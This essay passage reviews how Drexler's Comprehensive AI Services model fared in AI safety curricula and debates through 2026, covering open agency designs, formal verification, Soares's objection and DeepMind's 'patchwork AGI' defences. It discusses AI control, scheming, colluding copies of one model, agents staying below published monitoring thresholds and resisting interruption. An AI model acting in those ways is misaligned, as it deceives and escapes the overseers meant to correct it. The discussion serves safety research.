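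The late-2022 edition also assigned the second half of Ngo's section, where some of his ideas resemble Drexler's. Ngo prefers to think of recursive improvement as AI systems advancing AI research, rather than one AGI rewriting its own code. He also expects superintelligence to be a large group of AGIs by default, because copying an AGI would be easy and useful. But each member of that group would be general on its own, while Drexler's services are general only as a collection.

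### Does AGI need goals?

The participant who noticed the changed reading in October 2021 worried about its effect. Before the course, this participant had never considered that AGI might not be directed towards goals. AI systems are trained with an objective function, a mathematical measure of success, so it had seemed to follow that a superintelligence would try to reshape its environment to score well on that measure. Popular introductions to the subject seemed to assume the same. Only Ngo's "Goals and agency" had shown the participant that AGI didn't logically have to be goal-directed, and now all the required readings for the second week seemed to assume that it would be.

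Ngo agreed that the question was important but said he wasn't fully happy with any of the posts on it. He considered using his own report, then chose *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which he thought handled the question better.

Carlsmith explains what it would mean for a system to be goal-directed in a worrying way and why people seem likely to build such systems. This answers the complaint that the course had skipped a step, but it doesn't give participants a detailed alternative, as Shah's summary of Drexler would have. By late 2022 Carlsmith's report had also become optional, and that week's core readings included a newer paper by Ngo on how dangerous goals might develop in systems trained with deep learning.

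The early list had offered more on both sides of the dispute over CAIS. Besides the required essay on whether people would build goal-directed agents, it included optional readings such as Gwern Branwen's essay on tools and agents and Shah's "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour". Shah's essay makes much the same point as Drexler's discussion of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A participant who did the optional readings could therefore have followed most of the dispute without reading Drexler's report.

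### Drexler's questions without his name

Participants also encountered Drexler's model in the week on governance. The core readings in both 2022 versions include Dafoe's 2020 essay, which has one sentence on CAIS, and the first two sections of Clifton's agenda. These subjects were less prominent in the adapted list, where Clifton was optional and the required reading from Dafoe was part of the 2018 agenda. But Dafoe and Clifton use the model to widen the range of risks that people study, and a participant would not have learned from them why Drexler thought services might be safer than agents.

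Several exercises and discussion prompts in Ngo's late-2022 edition raise questions that had been central to the argument over CAIS:

- Participants list the individual tasks in machine learning research and decide which ones people have already automated, which they could soon automate and which would be hardest. Drexler's case for services begins with the same exercise.
- They consider whether a highly intelligent AGI that cares only about a short, bounded period would still seek things like survival and resources. Shah and Wei Dai had disagreed about a similar case, the planner that works for an hour and stops.
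- They look for a task in which a team has little advantage over the best individual, and ask why dividing it up doesn't help. Ngo had used the writing of his own essay as an example of such a task.
- They discuss whether it makes sense to treat a company or a country as an agent with goals, given that it consists of many people.

None of these exercises mentions Drexler, and they may not have come from his report, since other researchers had asked similar questions. The first and third were already in the adapted list. After dropping the summary, the course still included some of the problems that CAIS had raised, but participants had to work through them without Drexler's answers.

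### Reading lists since 2023

Later reading lists cover Drexler's model even less. In the first six weeks of its winter 2023–24 curriculum, MATS assigned part of chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but nothing by Drexler. One discussion question was whether larger language models with scaffolding (software that connects a model to tools or organises its work) would be enough to produce AGI, which touches on the old argument about structured systems.

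Bostrom's work then begins to disappear from the reading lists too, although his thesis is still taught. The *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), which has the same format as the Cambridge course, lists neither Bostrom nor Drexler. Its introduction to the week on goals states that sophisticated systems with goals, "regardless of what those goals are", could pursue subgoals such as power. This claim is broader than Bostrom's, because it makes no exception for the short, finite goals on which Drexler based his reply.

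The student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) lists weekly topics but no readings for its summer course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), so the readings could include work on Comprehensive AI Services. None of the topics is about AI services, and the first threat models listed are instrumental convergence and power-seeking.

80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* is a more direct test of what people now consider important, because the organisation chose works it thought represented the most influential ideas in the current debate. The list, which dates from May 2025 and has since been updated, includes Carlsmith on power-seeking but neither Drexler nor Bostrom. All eleven entries are from 2021 or later, so the absence of Drexler's 2019 report partly reflects a preference for recent work.

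The Center for AI Safety's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (AISES) has more room for older ideas. It has a chapter on the safety of single agents and others on complex systems and collective action. None of its chapter or section titles are about AI services, though the text may still mention Drexler.

Automated AI research, the starting point of Drexler's argument, has meanwhile become a major subject. The first week of the *AI Futurism Reading List*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used with fellows in 2026, is largely about how much AI could speed up its own development. 80,000 Hours lists *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to AGI. Drexler used the automation of research to argue that fast progress didn't require an agent. Redwood's list instead moves from the speed of progress to a week on how misaligned AI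 might take over, which covers what will motivate powerful systems and how likely they are to scheme, or hide their real aims while they seek power.

Several of these lists cover AI control, which means using AI systems safely even if they are trying to defeat their developers' safeguards. Redwood and the spring 2025 curriculum each give it a week, and MAIA combines it with methods for supervising systems that are hard for people to assess. Like Drexler's proposals, control can involve using one AI system to monitor another. But Drexler hoped that people could get the benefits of advanced AI largely without building dangerous agents, while control researchers prepare for the possibility that developers already have one.

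*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without a single power-seeking agent, because economies, governments and cultures could slowly stop serving people as AI takes over more of the work within them. It is one of 80,000 Hours' eleven current readings, and MAIA includes the subject among its threat models. The paper fills part of the role that CAIS had in Dafoe's essay, but it doesn't offer another way to build general AI. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a proposal for a system without goals of its own, is a newer candidate for that part of the role, but 80,000 Hours doesn't include it in the eleven either.

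## How researchers have used the model since language models arrived, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. By 2023 its later model GPT-4 could translate, summarise documents, write code and answer medical questions, though OpenAI hadn't built it for any one of those jobs. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. In the summer of 2023, he and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett each reassessed how much of the report still held.

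### One general model, many services

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (June 2023), Barnett described the picture he had taken from the report, though he acknowledged that Drexler might not have intended it. In that picture, developers train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computing power as they can. They start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, and automation spreads gradually until it begins to speed up AI research.

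Barnett argued that this picture left out foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Training a new model from scratch for each task made sense when budgets were tiny, as they mostly were in 2018, but it is extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

In his hypothetical example, automating any one task costs $1 trillion, so companies start with the most profitable tasks and reach the others only as the economy grows. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but a thousand tasks cost about $2 trillion instead of $1,000 trillion. Companies could then go from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything soon after the general model is built.

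Barnett thought the real change would be less abrupt, because each GPT model was only somewhat more general than the last. He guessed that automating almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training compute as automating a few valuable tasks. He expected a fast transition if the true figure was at the lower end of that range.

He still expected AI systems to specialise, because large general models are expensive to run. A company that needs only translation will compress its model until it translates just well enough. A chief executive's job might need all the generality available, so nobody would gain by compressing a model that does that job. Ngo had also used the chief executive as his example of a job that is hard to train an AI for one task at a time.

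Foundation models also concentrate the industry. Only a few firms can afford to train the best ones, and most important AI systems will be modified versions of those few, so a fault in one base model could spread throughout the economy. But a small number of developers is easier to control, and Barnett thought the two effects roughly cancelled out. A commenter on his post remembered Drexler saying that the whole system of services could exist on one floor of a DeepMind building. Barnett replied that concentration was consistent with CAIS but not implied by it.

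Drexler published his own review in July, using ChatGPT to write first drafts of the section summaries. He thought the abstract model fitted the new reality "quite well", even though the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He argued that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can give a general model a narrow role through further training or just through written instructions in a prompt.

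Drexler found support in language models for several of his older arguments. The models had acquired broad knowledge of the world from text, without first having to act and pursue goals in it. They had also learned a good deal about what people approve of, as he had hoped in the report that machine learning systems could. An AI that tries to serve people could consult such a model before doing something drastic. And developers were already using language models to produce training data and feedback for other language models, without any system rewriting itself.

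Drexler had argued in 2019 that a single general agent would have to hide enormous complexity inside one system. He later conceded that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)" by showing how one system could have broad abilities. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and he considered their development likely. He also found language models "far from reassuring" on safety, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also act out the worst kind of agent when prompted to.

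Barnett was right about the economics, and his point weakens the report more than he suggested. In 2019, part of the reason to expect services well before any comparable agent was that services would accumulate gradually. If one expensive model supplies nearly all of them, the gap between services and agents may be short. Drexler was right that a system's general knowledge doesn't determine how people will use it, but the ease of adaptation he welcomed also applies to agents. A developer who can turn a general model into a translator with a prompt can try to turn it into an agent the same way. By the spring of 2023 people were trying this with AutoGPT, a program that made a language model prompt itself in a loop.

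### Millions of copies

Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AI systems instead of one huge system that acts as a single entity, which started the longest argument in the discussion. A critic replied that everyone, including people who feared a single dominant agent, had expected AI systems to be copied. The critic thought the important question was whether the copies would behave like a society with internal factions. Copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values, the critic argued, and three big laboratories with three big models did not much resemble Drexler's modular economy.

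Barnett accepted that GPT-4 wasn't very modular, but wrote that it was "just a bounded service" and that its copies didn't plot together towards long-term goals. The critic thought this reflected how OpenAI sold the model more than the model itself, and expected companies to put later versions into AutoGPT-like programs and let them keep learning. He offered to make forecasts and reassess them in two years.

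A different reader asked who would find all the uses for AI in a world of foundation models. If one AGI does it, the result is central planning by an AI, which is hard to distinguish from the agent CAIS was meant to replace. An AI company could try, but it would have to develop products for ten thousand uses. If each business finds its own uses, many will want systems that act autonomously, as people already did with GPT-4. This reader still preferred a CAIS built on foundation models to one in which everybody trains their own models, because a few central models could refuse any customer's request to break the law.

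### Open agencies

By then, Drexler had changed the design. In *The Open Agency Model*, online by February 2023, he described how a group of AI systems could carry out a large project such as building a factory or developing a drug. People prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models produce many different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use their assessments to choose one. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the results and suggest revisions.

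An open agency keeps the plan maker and plan executor from the 2019 debate and places critics between them. Wei Dai had objected that a planner that runs for only an hour can still write a plan that kills everyone. In an open agency, that plan competes with other plans, and critics have a reason to expose it. Planners must also write down their plans so that other systems can act on them, and Drexler suggests rejecting any plan that its planner explains badly.

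The systems no longer have to be narrow. Drexler stresses that the model describes roles and relationships, so "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A very powerful general model could fill any or all of the roles. Safety then depends much more on keeping the roles separate than on limiting what each system knows.

Commenters doubted that an open agency would add much beyond giving an ordinary organisation AI tools. One also said that even well-behaved parts might compete for larger budgets, and that an open agency could be too slow to stop a hostile AGI. A defender replied that most of the checking could be automatic, and estimated that running the system this way would take 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware. He thought companies would pay for the extra hardware where a failure could bankrupt them. That is plausible for medicine or construction, but less so for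 a business whose rivals can accept the risk and let somebody else bear the harm.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and had worked alongside Drexler in Oxford, published a more mathematical version in December 2022, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It separates three activities. First, AI services help people build an understandable model of the world and a formal statement of what they want. A planner then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well according to both. The policy acts in the real world only after checks and human approval.

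The central idea is to check the policy against a set of models, because nobody knows which one is true. A commenter explained this with the task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The checker must prove that, under every model in the set, the policy has a probability of at least 1 − ε of producing the strawberries and having no other large effect, where ε is the greatest acceptable chance of failure. If a policy contains a hidden harmful step, the hope is that at least one model will predict the harm and the proof will fail. AI can help find the proof faster, but it can't make a false proof pass.

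The method gives no protection if reality lies outside M, or if people have defined a large effect wrongly. Davidad hypothesises that the model and the definition are feasible, and argues that if these hypotheses are wrong, people would find out before using the system. In 2024 he wrote that Safeguarded AI, his research programme at the British government funding agency ARIA, had made this draft largely outdated, though he still considered the programme an open agency architecture. LessWrong's topic page *Open Agency Architecture* credits the proposal to Davidad, Drexler and others. Some of Drexler's thinking about structured systems has in this way reached a publicly funded programme.

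### One component with the whole problem

An objection to all of these designs predates both open agency proposals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, raised it in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), a review of several research plans. He thought that if an AI system were divided into services, either the services would lack the central part of intelligence and achieve nothing important, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to pose the entire alignment problem on its own.

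Soares believed that a system's abilities would at some point generalise much further than its good behaviour. An AI could follow people's wishes throughout training, then stop in circumstances that training hadn't covered. If this happens to one service, it helps little that the others are harmless. Ngo had raised a similar dilemma in 2019, but he worried mostly about which system would coordinate the others. Soares's objection applies to any service that does the difficult thinking.

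Drexler answered that he had never assumed limited intelligence. He claimed that highly intelligent systems would find it hard to conspire. Large conspiracies are fragile even among people, because any member can defect. Developers can also deliberately make AI systems different from one another, and can keep them from building up trust by giving them no memory of earlier meetings.

Davidad agreed in his reply that one component would contain "enough AGI", and identified it as the planner, whose output would have to pass the formal check. He also accepted that his proposal avoided the central problem if that problem was to build an AI that humanity could defer to forever. He wanted something more temporary to get people through the dangerous period. A commenter thought this made the central problem sound harder than it was, since the difficulty already arises when an AI learns enough to do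 something impressive without killing anyone.

These replies concede Soares's premise that some component will be dangerous, and aim to contain it. That is a reasonable strategy, but it weakens the original attraction of CAIS, which was that most services would have no motive to cause harm. Drexler's version also needs critics whose faults differ from the planner's, and Barnett's point about common ancestry is a problem for that. If the planner and its critics are copies of one foundation model with different prompts, they may overlook the same things even without colluding. Using models from rival companies would help, though those companies train on much of the same text, including text generated by other models.

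In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system in which one part forms theories about the world and another uses them to answer questions, with both expressing uncertainty as probabilities. The system is designed to have no goals and take no actions. They would use it to help human scientists and to judge whether another AI's proposed action is too dangerous. Drexler allows agents among his components and relies on bounded tasks and the relations between systems, whereas Bengio and colleagues try to make a single powerful system safe by removing its agency. Scientist AI could serve as a critic in an open agency, provided that training a very capable predictor doesn't produce goals by accident.

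### Patchwork AGI

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind cited CAIS as a precedent for a more worrying possibility, which they called patchwork AGI. They argued that AGI might first appear as a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no single agent could. Agent A plans the report and delegates the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts the figures from them, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results.

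This example would fit in Drexler's report, but he mostly described developers who combine services on purpose and can test the combination. In the DeepMind scenario, agents that belong to different owners find and hire each other, and general ability could emerge without anyone having decided to create it or being responsible for its safety. Safety researchers have mostly examined single systems, so they might not notice this happening.

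The researchers propose four layers of defence, the first of which is the design of the market where the agents trade. Agents would work inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment whose connections to the outside world are monitored. Each would have an identity tied to a legal owner and would deposit money that it would lose if it caused harm. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became abnormal. Taxes would discourage agents from burdening others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding material to a shared database if 95 per cent of that material was already there.

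The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable off switch. The third is monitoring of the network, including searches for groups of agents that are becoming an "intelligence core". Some of the warning thresholds would be secret, because capable agents would learn to stay just below published ones. The last layer is external regulation, including insurance and liability rules. A court can hold a company responsible without finding any single employee guilty, and the researchers think the law could treat a group of agents similarly.

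"Distributional AGI Safety" acknowledges a conflict between safety and usefulness. Agents are valuable because they affect the real world, but every connection that lets them do so can also let harm spread outside the market. There may be too many transactions for people to check each one. Whoever runs the market would also have great power over it, and a patchwork AGI might take control of it.

So a structure that Drexler had recommended as safer appears here as a neglected risk. The two views still overlap. Drexler had warned that interacting services could develop dangerous behaviour that nobody designed, and the DeepMind researchers suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI because its transactions are visible, unlike the thoughts inside one model. But in their account this advantage depends on building institutions around the network, whereas Drexler expected much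 of it to come from the bounded tasks themselves.

### The forecast in late 2026

People still use CAIS in arguments about whether advanced AI will have goals. The essay *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes Drexler's model as a reason to think that AI need not be an agent or seek power by default, though it allows that there may be pressures in that direction. LessWrong's page of posts on the subject, *AI Services (CAIS)*, includes Owen Cotton-Barratt's January 2026 reading guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. The guide covers Drexler's recent writing more than the 2019 report, and advises readers to test his ideas against concrete examples.

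Section 12 of the report, where Drexler argued that AGI agents would offer no compelling value, is a good candidate for such a test. In late 2026, general models work as agents, alone and in large teams, on tasks that would take a person a day or more.

Developers use these agents because they are useful, which counts against Drexler's view of what people would want. Companies didn't need a separate specialised service for each step of a software project. In 2019 Shah expected integrated systems to win at most tasks eventually, and in software they quickly did. One reader of Drexler's 2023 review also pointed out that the report underestimated how valuable an agent would be to somebody who simply wants more money, if it could earn that money in any way it found and with almost no supervision.

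Drexler's own definitions give him a partial defence. An agent that works on a software task for a day and then stops can count as a service, because it delivers a bounded result in bounded time. The usefulness of such agents doesn't show that anyone benefits from an AI with open-ended goals of its own, the kind he most wanted to avoid. But the defence weakens as tasks get longer, because a month-long project can require an agent to acquire resources, deal with people and protect its work from interruption. Ngo had warned that "service" might lose its definite meaning at about this stage.

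Drexler's account of AI research has held up better. As he predicted, developers are automating AI development task by task, though the same few general models do many of the tasks.

Large teams of agents are harder to classify. They divide labour as an open agency does, and one agent can check another's work. But if they are all copies of one model, they also resemble the unified system that Barnett's critic described in 2023. He was right that companies would turn language models into agents. He also predicted that the copies would share the same values and act together if they ever turned against people. Success at long tasks is little evidence about that prediction, because it concerns the agents' motives.
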